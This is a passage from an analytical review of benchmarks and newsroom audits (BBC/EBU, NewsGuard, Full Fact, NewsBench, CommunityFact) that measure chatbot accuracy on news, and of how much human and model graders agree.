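Xu and colleagues chose three days because coverage in their pilot studies peaked within 48 to 72 hours, and longer windows added mostly repetition. This reason concerns the amount of coverage, but corrections can be few and late, and a single official finding can overturn a hundred earlier articles. Since o4-mini wrote the claims from evidence that ended at *T* + 3, the "fixed" label also reflects only what had been reported by then. If the coroner in the warehouse fire had taken two weeks, "Twelve people died" would have stayed labeled "Real" permanently.

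The names in a claim also affect the answers. To detect memorised material, Xu and colleagues replaced the names in the claims and evidence with invented ones. Another model, Qwen3-30B Instruct, then became more accurate on the early evidence, rising from 64.6% to 81.6%, but less accurate on the evidence available three days after the headline, falling from 76.8% to 71.3%. With real names, the model had apparently relied on associations from its training with the people and countries involved. The invented names may also have made it less likely to give a definite answer in general.

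### Labels from crowd-written notes

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) uses claims that people actually posted. The claims' labels come from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X in which volunteers add corrections or context to posts. X shows a note publicly only after enough contributors with different viewpoints have rated it helpful.

The researchers took notes written in 2025 from an archive that ended on 27 March 2026. The gap of about three months gave the ratings time to settle, so the labels can reflect far more reaction than a three-day window allows. The researchers kept helpful notes about politics and finance in five languages and excluded notes about images and video. GPT-5.5 turned the posts and notes into 15,992 claims that make sense on their own. A claim is labeled false if the note refutes it and true if the note supports it.

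In an audit, independent judgements of the claims agreed with 90.3% of the labels. Some disagreements arose because GPT-5.5 had changed the claim slightly, for example by confusing "the highest" with "among the highest". Others concerned contested matters, such as the status of Kashmir, or notes that addressed the context of a claim instead of the claim itself, and neither fits a choice between true and false.

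| Model | Macro-F1, direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

These scores are for the 3,578 most recent claims. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5 nano did no better than always answering "True", which would give a macro-F1 of about 0.39. Search helped all three models, and the weakest model with search beat every model without it.

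Part of that gain may come from hindsight. The models searched the web in 2026 to check claims from 2025, and by then fact-checks and other later reports were online. Singh and colleagues told the models to look for evidence relevant to the claim's date, but this is a weaker safeguard than limiting the search by date. When they also gave the models the links from the note, Grok 4.3 gained another 2.0 points and GPT-5 nano 1.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant change. Singh and colleagues point out that once a helpful note exists, most of the checking has been done. The test is therefore a better measure of whether a model can find an existing correction than of whether it could have judged the post on the day it appeared.

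### Real entertainment stories called fake

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tests how often models label real celebrity stories from *FakeNewsNet* as fake. Each model read an article and labeled it real or fake without web search. Lai compared 1,421 real entertainment stories with 379 real hard-news stories from the same collection, including one on the toxicology findings after the musician Prince's death.

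| Model | Entertainment stories called fake | Hard-news stories called fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

To test whether the gossipy style led GPT-5.2 to call the entertainment stories fake, Lai had DeepSeek V3.2 rewrite 50 of them as hard news. GPT-5.2 called 11 of the originals fake and 16 of the rewrites. The sample is small, and the rewriting cut the articles by about 40%, so the increase may not be due to style. Still, the result suggests that a sober tone alone would not have stopped GPT-5.2 from calling some of the stories fake.

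Lai also read the reasons the two more sceptical models gave for 85 of their errors. In about two fifths of these, the models treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. That is reasonable when a model has only the article's text, but this test had no "Ambiguous" option. If it had, GPT-5.2 might have chosen it for some of the stories it called fake.

Telling DeepSeek V3.2 that it was an expert in checking entertainment news corrected 77 of its 155 errors. The same instruction corrected only 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones. DeepSeek also changed its answer on 94 of the 249 entertainment stories it had called fake when Lai repeated the original test, even though Lai had set the model's randomness as low as the software allowed.

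Shu and colleagues labeled everything on E! Online "real", so a few of the stories that GPT-5.2 rejected may have been wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain why it rejected one in five. The low rejection rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are harder to interpret, because a model that called every story real would have a rate of zero. Lai measured detection of fake stories only for DeepSeek V3.2, which identified about half of them.

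## Audits of public chatbots by newsrooms and fact-checkers

In a typical audit by a newsroom or fact-checker, journalists put questions to public chatbots, read the whole answers, and grade them against their own reporting and knowledge of the subject. They seldom write gold labels in advance, so they can ask the open questions that people actually ask and notice faults that a comparison with gold labels would miss, such as an invented quotation. But each grade depends on one journalist's judgement.

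For an early audit, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024), researchers at Oxford collected 300 answers from three chatbots to 100 questions about the British general election of July 2024. They compared some of the answers with verdicts from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. One question was whether patient satisfaction with the National Health Service had reached a record high under the last Labour government. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* reports Full Fact's answer, which would not fit a yes-or-no answer key: public satisfaction peaked in 2010, just after Labour left power, and no consistent measure of patient satisfaction covers the service's whole history.

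### The BBC's first study

The BBC published its first audit, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, in February 2025. On 5 and 6 December 2024 it had asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions on topics people had searched for on Google over the previous year, such as "Is vaping bad for you?" and "What caused the Valencia floods?" Each question began with the instruction "Use BBC News sources where possible". The BBC normally blocks these companies' crawlers but lifted the blocks for the study.

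Forty-five BBC journalists graded answers on subjects they covered, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. Many found their own articles among the sources. They rated each answer on seven criteria: accuracy, sourcing, impartiality, separating opinion from fact, editorialising, context, and how well it represented the BBC's reporting. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

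The journalists found at least one significant issue in 51% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 91%. The BBC reports 362 answers, but its results tables add up to 323. In those tables, 31% of the answers have significant problems with accuracy and 27% with sourcing.

Grading accuracy and sourcing separately distinguishes factuality from faithfulness. When the BBC asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot used a BBC page from 2022 and wrote that Nicola Sturgeon had "recently" launched a new referendum campaign. The answer was faithful to the page, but Sturgeon was no longer in office. In an answer about shoplifting, Copilot cited BBC articles for details they did not contain, such as charges against four offenders in Bath. Some appear to come from a police website, so they may well have been true.

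The BBC's summary probably overstates the share of quotes from BBC articles that were altered or missing from the article cited. Its headline figure of 13% wrongly divides eight faulty quotes by the 62 answers that contained quotes, rather than by the total number of quotes, and an answer can contain several.

### Twenty-two broadcasters, 14 languages

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, repeated the study on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the same four chatbots between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to extra local questions. Each broadcaster's project team then checked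 every issue that a journalist had marked as significant.

The published accuracy figure of 20% includes misquotations. The results tables show 464 answers, or 17%, when only significant factual errors are counted.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual errors | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
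| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with significant issues but the fewest with significant factual errors. Its high total comes from sourcing. An answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant issue, even if it correctly answered a simple question, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link.

Gemini also tended to write phrases like "according to RTVE" and then link to a different outlet or to nothing. The journalists found this in 54% of its answers, but in no more than 4% of any other chatbot's. The EBU and BBC suggest that the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may have caused this. If so, people who don't give that instruction would see fewer false attributions.

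Outdated information was one of the most common factual errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the pope, although he had died on 21 April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The journalists had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it, so that later developments would not count against it.

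The questions varied widely in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of those about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The earthquake was no longer a developing story, but reports from every stage of it were still online. Some chatbots repeated an early estimate from the US Geological Survey that the toll might be between 10,000 and 100,000. Perplexity told the Italian broadcaster Rai that these figures were not officially confirmed, but did not say that they were a forecast made just after the earthquake.

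In the BBC's own part of the study, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size. The comparison is rough, partly because the first study used paid versions of some chatbots and the second used only free ones.

When the second study came out, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Apparently no new edition had appeared by July 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU appeal for accountability from AI companies, still cites the October 2025 figures.

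### Finding the article behind an excerpt

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested only whether AI search tools credit news articles correctly, which a chatbot can fail to do even when its facts are right. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and copied a passage from each article. They gave each passage to eight search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. Pasting any of the passages into Google returned the original article among the first three results.

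The chatbots rarely declined to answer when they could not find the article, and instead gave wrong or speculative answers. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Some chatbots invented links or cited republished copies. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation.

This test measures attribution, not accuracy. Its gold labels are very reliable because anyone can read a headline and a date off the page. But the labels stay correct even if the article is false, so a tool that traced a passage to a mistaken story would get full marks. Few people ask a chatbot to identify the source of a paragraph, and the task also differs from the sourcing question in the broadcasters' study, where journalists checked whether the pages a chatbot had cited supported its claims.

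### Asking about known falsehoods

NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news websites, keeps a database of false claims in circulation. In its audits, it asks chatbots about some of these claims and records whether each response debunks the claim, repeats it or declines to answer.

In August 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reproduces the findings, the share of prompts they left unanswered fell from 31% to zero as they began to search the web. NewsGuard considers this a key factor in the increase.

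The figures give a rough idea of how much it explains. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, so the share of their answers that repeated a false claim was

18 / 69 ≈ 26%

If the chatbots had answered every prompt in 2025 and the same share of their answers had been wrong as before, the rate would have risen from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual increase. The rest must have another cause, such as searches that turned up unreliable websites, unless the prompts chatbots used to decline were harder than the others.

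Audits can also count a refusal to answer as a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report for NewsGuard that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The 53% is not comparable with the 35% from the year before because it includes these refusals, which leave the reader uninformed but do not repeat the falsehood.

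*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a July 2026 audit in which 11 chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources and systems that the chatbots rely on in each language. The audit used only ten claims, so a single claim that most chatbots repeated in Mandarin but not in English could account for much of the gap.

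A joint test in August 2026 by NewsGuard and NPR, the US public radio network, had more favourable results. The chatbots mostly rebutted foreign propaganda and did better than search engines.

All these rates apply to falsehoods that NewsGuard chose because they were spreading, so the rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary news questions. The labels should be fairly reliable, though, because NewsGuard has investigated each claim instead of taking the answer from a single article.

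In June 2025 a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied it, citing tracking data that showed none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. By then the *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates 75 and 100 out of 100 for trustworthiness, had carried the story. Chatbots repeated it, and NewsGuard attributes this to their tendency to reflect whatever is most widespread online. NewsGuard marked their answers wrong, but a benchmark that took its gold label from either outlet would have marked them right.

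### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images, miscaptioned videos and false claims before and after publishing its own articles about them. Its August 2026 analysis covers ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini.

Many of the mistakes the chatbots made before publication involved images or video. ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real. Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Other mistakes involved text. For example, Grok wrongly denied that Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

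The list of mistakes from after publication is much shorter. It no longer includes ChatGPT or Grok for the Artemis image, but it does include both Gemini 2.5 models. Grok still mistook a faked photo of people linking arms around a power plant in Iran for a real one. ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash had made the same mistake earlier but are no longer listed for it.

A chatbot that gets a claim right only after a fact-check has appeared may be relying on the fact-check. Its score on a set of old claims would then mostly measure how well it finds other people's corrections, as with the notes in *CommunityFact*. This is plausible given the experiments in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, where models checked claims poorly from memory (macro-F1 between 0.1 and 0.3) and improved mainly when researchers gave them good evidence.

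But answers can change between the two rounds for other reasons. Other fact-checkers may publish, the company may update its chatbot, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on the same day. If a chatbot gets a claim wrong half the time at random, and an auditor retests only the claims it got wrong, about half of those mistakes will disappear without any new evidence. After publication, Grok also made a new mistake, stating that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

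An auditor could isolate the effect of the fact-check by asking each question several times in both rounds and including some claims whose fact-checks were finished but not yet published. If the chatbots improved only on claims with published fact-checks, the articles would be the likely reason. Recording whether the chatbots cited the fact-checks would also help. The mistakes that persisted are easier to interpret, because they show that publishing a correction does not ensure that a chatbot will find or use it. For a fake picture, the chatbot also has to match the image to the one in the article.

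### Why audits look worse than question sets

In the two-week test by Suzgun and colleagues, the better chatbots chose the BBC's answer more than 90% of the time. The EBU and BBC found a significant issue in 45% of answers. These results are compatible, mainly because they measure different things.

A multiple-choice test records only the chosen letter, so it cannot detect missing links, altered quotations or one-sided context, which account for most of the 45%. Counting only significant factual errors lowers the figure to 17%.

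A free-form answer also contains many statements, and one bad statement is enough for the whole answer to be marked wrong, as under the strict rule for marking summaries. Suppose the average answer made ten factual statements, each equally likely to be correct and independent of the others. If 17% of answers had significant errors, about 98% of statements would be free of them. Another 31% of answers had only minor inaccuracies, so 48% had some factual error, which corresponds to about 94% of statements being entirely correct. With five statements per answer, these figures would be 96% and 88%. The real figures are probably somewhat lower because errors tend to cluster. An answer based on an old article, for example, is likely to contain several outdated facts but counts only once.

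Journalists can also judge answers more finely than a quiz can. One local question was about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court quashed after 38 years. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began earlier, while the appeal was underway. Asking only whether the police had reopened the case would not have revealed the error. The BBC's reviewer called it materially unfair to the police and likely to lead to a complaint.

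The questions also differ. The broadcasters asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator and why the US had bombed Yemen, which have no short reference answers. They also asked for a death toll, a kind of question that *LiveNewsBench* tries to exclude. The results on the Myanmar earthquake fit the suspicion that chatbots do worse on facts that have changed during the reporting, although the 47% includes missing context and other faults besides wrong numbers.

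Finally, the two tests used different models. The broadcasters tested the free versions available in mid-2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Most of the chatbots in the two-week test were newer and stronger. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, because nobody has put the same questions to the same models in both formats and had journalists grade the free-form answers.

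### Interests, selection and old models

Publishers compete with chatbots for readers, and some are in legal disputes with the companies whose products they assess. The BBC has threatened to sue Perplexity over its use of BBC reporting, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. CBC/Radio-Canada, whose English and French services took part in the broadcasters' study, is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. The study's foreword calls for more control over how chatbots use publishers' work and for regulators to act.

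The auditors' main safeguard was to hide the chatbots' names from the graders. This prevents a journalist from punishing a particular company, and Perplexity had the lowest share of answers with significant issues. But the journalists knew that a chatbot had written every answer, so they could still have been harder on machines in general. Neither broadcaster study mixed in answers written by people, which would have shown how often journalists find "significant issues" in one another's work. The EBU and BBC concede that all media organisations sometimes make errors of this kind, but argue that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them.

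Critics can also object that the auditors select the questions. The EBU and BBC reply that they took theirs from real searches and did not choose them to trip up the chatbots. From a longlist, they kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published something, regardless of difficulty. They also had to settle the questions well in advance, which excluded many breaking stories and probably made the test easier. Still, rates for individual questions ranged from 9% to 48%, so the average depends a good deal on which 30 were chosen, and collecting 2,709 answers does not remove that uncertainty. The objection applies more strongly to reading NewsGuard's or Full Fact's results as general error rates, since both deliberately ask about falsehoods.

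Grading answers by hand is slow, and the chatbots change in the meantime. Journalists told the EBU and BBC that checking a single answer could take several hours. By the time the report came out in October 2025, free ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, though free Gemini still ran on 2.5 Flash. The EBU and BBC say that free versions change less than paid ones, and they want faster methods so they can test more often. Their figures are now about 18 months old. Full Fact found mistakes in the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro too, but a list of mistakes doesn't show whether mistakes have become less common.

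## How well graders agree on what is false

The broadcasters' journalists gave each answer one mark for accuracy, however many claims it contained. A grader can instead mark each claim separately. This gives a finer score and makes it easier to compare graders, because it shows which claims they disagree about.

### Grading an answer claim by claim

The grader, usually a language model, splits the answer into short claims, gives each a verdict, and combines the verdicts into a score, much as in a test against one article. Here, it also has to look for evidence on each claim.

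The method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, which researchers have mainly used to grade short biographies. The grader compares each claim with a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. The score of one answer is

*f* = (claims that the source supports) / (all claims in the answer)

and the model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the questions it answers. The score counts only the errors in what a model writes, not what it leaves out, so a model can raise its score by giving fewer facts or by declining to answer.

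SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) looks for evidence with Google searches. *FactAlign* (2024) searched Wikipedia instead to save money. Its counts of supported claims in each answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but the correlation for unsupported claims was only 0.82, so changing the evidence affected negative verdicts more than positive ones.

According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of FActScore, the original assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. The last assumption is reasonable for an encyclopedia but not for news. In the invented warehouse fire, a grader searching the web could find both Monday's toll of 12 and the coroner's toll of 9.

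### How NewsBench works

NewsBench applies this method to news and politics. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, made the test and published the first results in May 2026. Of its 3,135 prompts, 1,500 came from Reddit and other places where people discuss politics online, experts wrote 750, and 885 are synthetic. About a third of all the prompts concern current events, and Forum AI replaces roughly 500 prompts a month.

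Wilde and colleagues gave the prompts to four models (Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) as available on 10 May 2026. The models could search the web and were instructed to answer accurately and concisely and to say when they were uncertain. NewsBench also grades political neutrality and the quality of the cited sources, but only the factual part is relevant here.

Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and former officials set the general standards and settle difficult cases. Subject specialists apply them. Specialists with fact-checking experience also led the writing of the standard for factual claims, because the task resembles ordinary fact-checking.

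A model extracts the claims from each answer. Each claim must make sense on its own, be specific enough to check, contain a single assertion, and keep the meaning of the original. The grader then applies the dated standard described earlier, calling a claim "true" unless the evidence clearly contradicts it. A claim with no evidence either way therefore passes in NewsBench but would count against the model in FActScore.

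### How often the experts agreed

To test the standard, at least two specialists independently labelled each of about 300 claims. Wilde and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were distributed at random. The specialists' alpha was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51), where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

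The test set was designed to contain 20% false claims. If each specialist called about that share false, two of them labelling at random would disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the claims. An alpha of 0.39 then means that they disagreed on about 0.61 × 32%, or 20%. They agreed on the other 80%, but mostly on claims that both called true. By the same calculation, when one specialist called a claim false, the other agreed only about half the time.

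Experts agreed much better on whether an answer was politically neutral (alpha of 0.72) than on whether it was factually accurate. They had a detailed flowchart for judging neutrality, while the factual standard left more to the grader. Wilde and colleagues found that most factual disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can know of the same government statements and still disagree about whether they amount to "most states".

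When two trained fact-checkers disagreed about a claim, a senior expert chose the gold label. For about a fifth of the claims, the gold label therefore probably reflects one person's decision.

### How well the model judge agreed with the experts

The four models' answers contained about 190,000 claims, too many to check by hand, so a model judge built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 graded them, searching the web when needed. The judge's macro-F1 on the experts' test claims was 0.69.

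The published precision and recall figures imply that the judge caught roughly three quarters of the claims the experts had labelled false, but also rejected about a quarter of those they had labelled true. Since the experts had labelled roughly 80% of the claims true, around half of the judge's "false" verdicts contradicted them. The judge agreed with the experts on 74% of the claims overall, less than if it had called every claim true. Forum AI's launch post, *Introducing NewsBench*, reports 86% agreement between the judges and experts, which matches the neutrality judge's result but not the factual judge's.

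Model judges do much better when they can compare an answer with a gold label. In the BBC test without answer options, three judges from different companies gave average scores within one point of each other. The NewsBench judge has no gold label, so it has to find the evidence and decide how strict to be.

Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors by the experts. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these, the judge was either right or had found a real problem that made its verdict arguable. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Including the verdicts the experts had agreed with, Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

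That figure overstates how well the judge did. The standard requires graders to call ambiguous claims true, so a "false" verdict on an ambiguous claim is an error under NewsBench's rules, even if a reasonable person could defend it. Wilde and colleagues do not say how many of the 60% were ambiguous and how many clearly false. They also do not report a similar review of claims that the judge accepted and the experts rejected. Still, the review shows that some of the gold labels are probably wrong.

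The judge's error rates on the test set cannot hold for ordinary claims. If it rejected a quarter of all true claims, it would have marked at least a quarter of every model's claims false, but the highest share for any model was 4.3%. The true claims in the test set must have been unusually hard to judge, or the judge worked differently in the full run. Its false-alarm rate on typical claims is therefore unknown, and a rate of only 1% or 2% could account for a large share of the errors it reported.

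### Longer answers contain more errors

By the judge's verdicts, 91.1% of GPT-5.5's answers contained no false claim, compared with 58.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's. These figures depend partly on how much each model writes, because one false claim is enough to fail an answer, as under the strict rule for marking summaries. Claude Opus 4.7 made about 17 claims per answer, 4.3% of them false. If errors were independent, the formula for that rule would put the share of its answers with at least one false claim at

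1 − 0.957¹⁷ ≈ 53%

The actual share was 41.1%.

| Model | Claims per answer | Claims judged false | Answers with a false claim, predicted | Answers with a false claim, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |

The formula's predictions are too high for all four models, probably because errors cluster. The predictions are only approximate because answers vary in length and the published error rates are averages over answers rather than over all claims.

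The two measures also rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 made more errors per claim than Grok 4.3, but Grok had more answers with an error. Grok's longer answers explain only part of this reversal, because the formula accounts for length and still predicts more answers with an error for Claude. Claude's errors may also have been concentrated in fewer answers. If Claude had made as few claims per answer as Gemini, the formula would predict errors in 40% of its answers instead of 53%, so length accounts for more than half of the predicted gap between Claude and Gemini. Length explains much less of GPT-5.5's lead over Claude. At GPT-5.5's length, Claude would still have errors in about 46% of its answers, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5.

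Someone who wants a short, reliable answer may prefer the share of answers without errors, while someone who wants as much correct information as possible may prefer the rate per claim. Neither measure reflects how serious an error is, because every false claim counts the same. Forum AI lists stock prices off by a few dollars and market dates off by a day, but it also reports that Gemini gave the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums for 2026 as 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%.

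The launch post gives a 90% chance that an answer about the US midterm elections is flawed, but this figure includes political slant and citations of foreign state-controlled media as well as factual errors. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, compared with about 30% of answers on all subjects.

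### Do fact-checking organisations agree?

Professional fact-checkers publish verdicts on the same politicians and rumours, so researchers can compare those verdicts without setting up an experiment. The results range from frequent disagreement to almost none, largely because researchers count disagreements differently.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". The sample was small. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) report in *Appendix C* that Lim collected 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post about candidates in the 2016 presidential election, and found 77 claims that clearly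 matched. That is 24% of the Post's fact-checks but under 7% of PolitiFact's.

The same researchers compared many more verdicts in the main article, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023). They used a program to look for matching claims in 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between 2016 and 2022, and found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims. The two sites gave 521 of these (69.6%) the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

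| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses a finer set of ratings | 98 |
| The two sites focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact differed | 57 |
| One site checked earlier, when the claim was still unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction was over a 2014 column by the politician Ben Carson, who wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took the word to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American.

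Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree closely. That is a fair description of how rarely the sites reach opposite verdicts, but a benchmark builder must give each claim one label, and some of the differences the study sets aside would change that label. In April 2021, Snopes rated as "Unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it "False". Both verdicts may have been reasonable when they were published, but a benchmark with fixed labels could contain either one.

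Measured agreement also depends on whether similar ratings are merged. Snopes rated as "False" a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. PolitiFact rated a nearly identical claim "Mostly False" because the budget for lawmakers' offices had risen. Merging "False" with "Mostly False" removes this disagreement. Lee and colleagues did this, and also merged "True" with "Mostly True", but agreement rose only from 69.6% to 74.2% because labels such as "Mixture" and "Miscaptioned" still didn't clearly fit either category.

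The 57 pairs with different key facts are not disagreements, because the two sites were rating different claims. For example, Snopes confirmed that five people had died in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, while PolitiFact rejected a claim that only one had died that day. Removing such pairs makes sense, but the researchers looked for them only among claims with different ratings. The program probably also matched some different claims that both sites rated false, and these still count as agreement.

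Chance also raises raw agreement when most claims are false, as they are on fact-checking sites. Two organisations that each picked 80% of claims at random to rate as false would agree on 68% of them. Lee and colleagues, unlike Wilde and colleagues, do not correct for chance, so their percentages are not comparable with the NewsBench alpha.

### Choosing the same claims

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found far more overlap between PolitiFact and the Post than Lim did. Of 513 statements by Donald Trump as president that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, 77.4% were also in the Post's database. The overlap was high because the Post tried to record every false or misleading claim Trump made in office and collected more than 30,000. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact statements, Snopes had also checked only 8 and FactCheck.org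 21.

The Post and PolitiFact both rated the severity of 109 statements, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.45. They nearly always agreed on the worst falsehoods, but the Post's ratings of statements that PolitiFact rated "half true" looked almost random. For example, Trump claimed to have won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave this claim its harshest ordinary rating, but PolitiFact rated it half true because Trump had received an award for donating land.

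Markowitz and colleagues report nearly complete agreement on whether a statement was false at all. Some of that agreement follows from the design, because the Post's database contains only false and misleading statements. A statement that the Post had checked and found true would be missing from the database and would count as a difference in selection, not a disagreement. The database lacked 35% of the statements rated "half true" and about 20% of those with more serious ratings, as one would expect if the Post had found some of the half-truths acceptable. Better evidence of agreement is that the Post listed as false only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true. The comparisons with Snopes and FactCheck.org found no conflicting verdicts.

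These organisations probably agree with one another more than the NewsBench specialists do, but their task is easier. They choose claims they can settle, spend longer on each, and can use a middle rating when in doubt. They also read one another's work. PolitiFact, for example, cited Snopes in its article about DMX, so the two verdicts were not independent. The NewsBench specialists had to label whatever a chatbot had written either true or false, including vague claims that a fact-checking site would have ignored.

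Splitting answers into single claims removes one source of disagreement. Two fact-checkers who agree about every claim in a statement can still rate the whole statement differently. Nieminen and Sankari, in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, found that 279 of 858 PolitiFact articles (33%) gave one rating to a statement that contained several claims.

### How much of a gap could be disagreement

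If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes for every model, its errors make the differences between models harder to see but do not reverse their order. Errors that fall mainly on one model are more likely to change the ranking.

The review figures imply that the experts originally rejected roughly 37% of all "false" verdicts, since 60% of the disputed verdicts and 85% of the total were defensible. If the experts were right every time, and the mistaken verdicts affected only Claude Opus 4.7, its error rate would fall from 4.3% to about 2.7% of claims, still three times GPT-5.5's 0.85%. Disagreement over "false" verdicts could then explain nearly half of the gap between the two models.

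The same 1.6-point correction is larger than the differences among the other three models. Claude's rate is 1.2 points above Gemini's and 0.7 above Grok's. NewsBench therefore provides fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 made the fewest errors, but little evidence about how the other three rank.

This estimate leaves out false claims that the judge missed, which could matter most for GPT-5.5 because the judge runs partly on the same model. Judges in the first FACTS Grounding test scored their own model's answers about three points higher on average. A judge may also accept a false claim because it learned the same falsehood in training, especially if it can judge a claim without searching the web. The judge would have to miss about two thirds of GPT-5.5's false claims and none of Claude's to close the remaining gap between them. That seems unlikely, but Wilde and colleagues do not report the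 judge's accuracy separately for each model.

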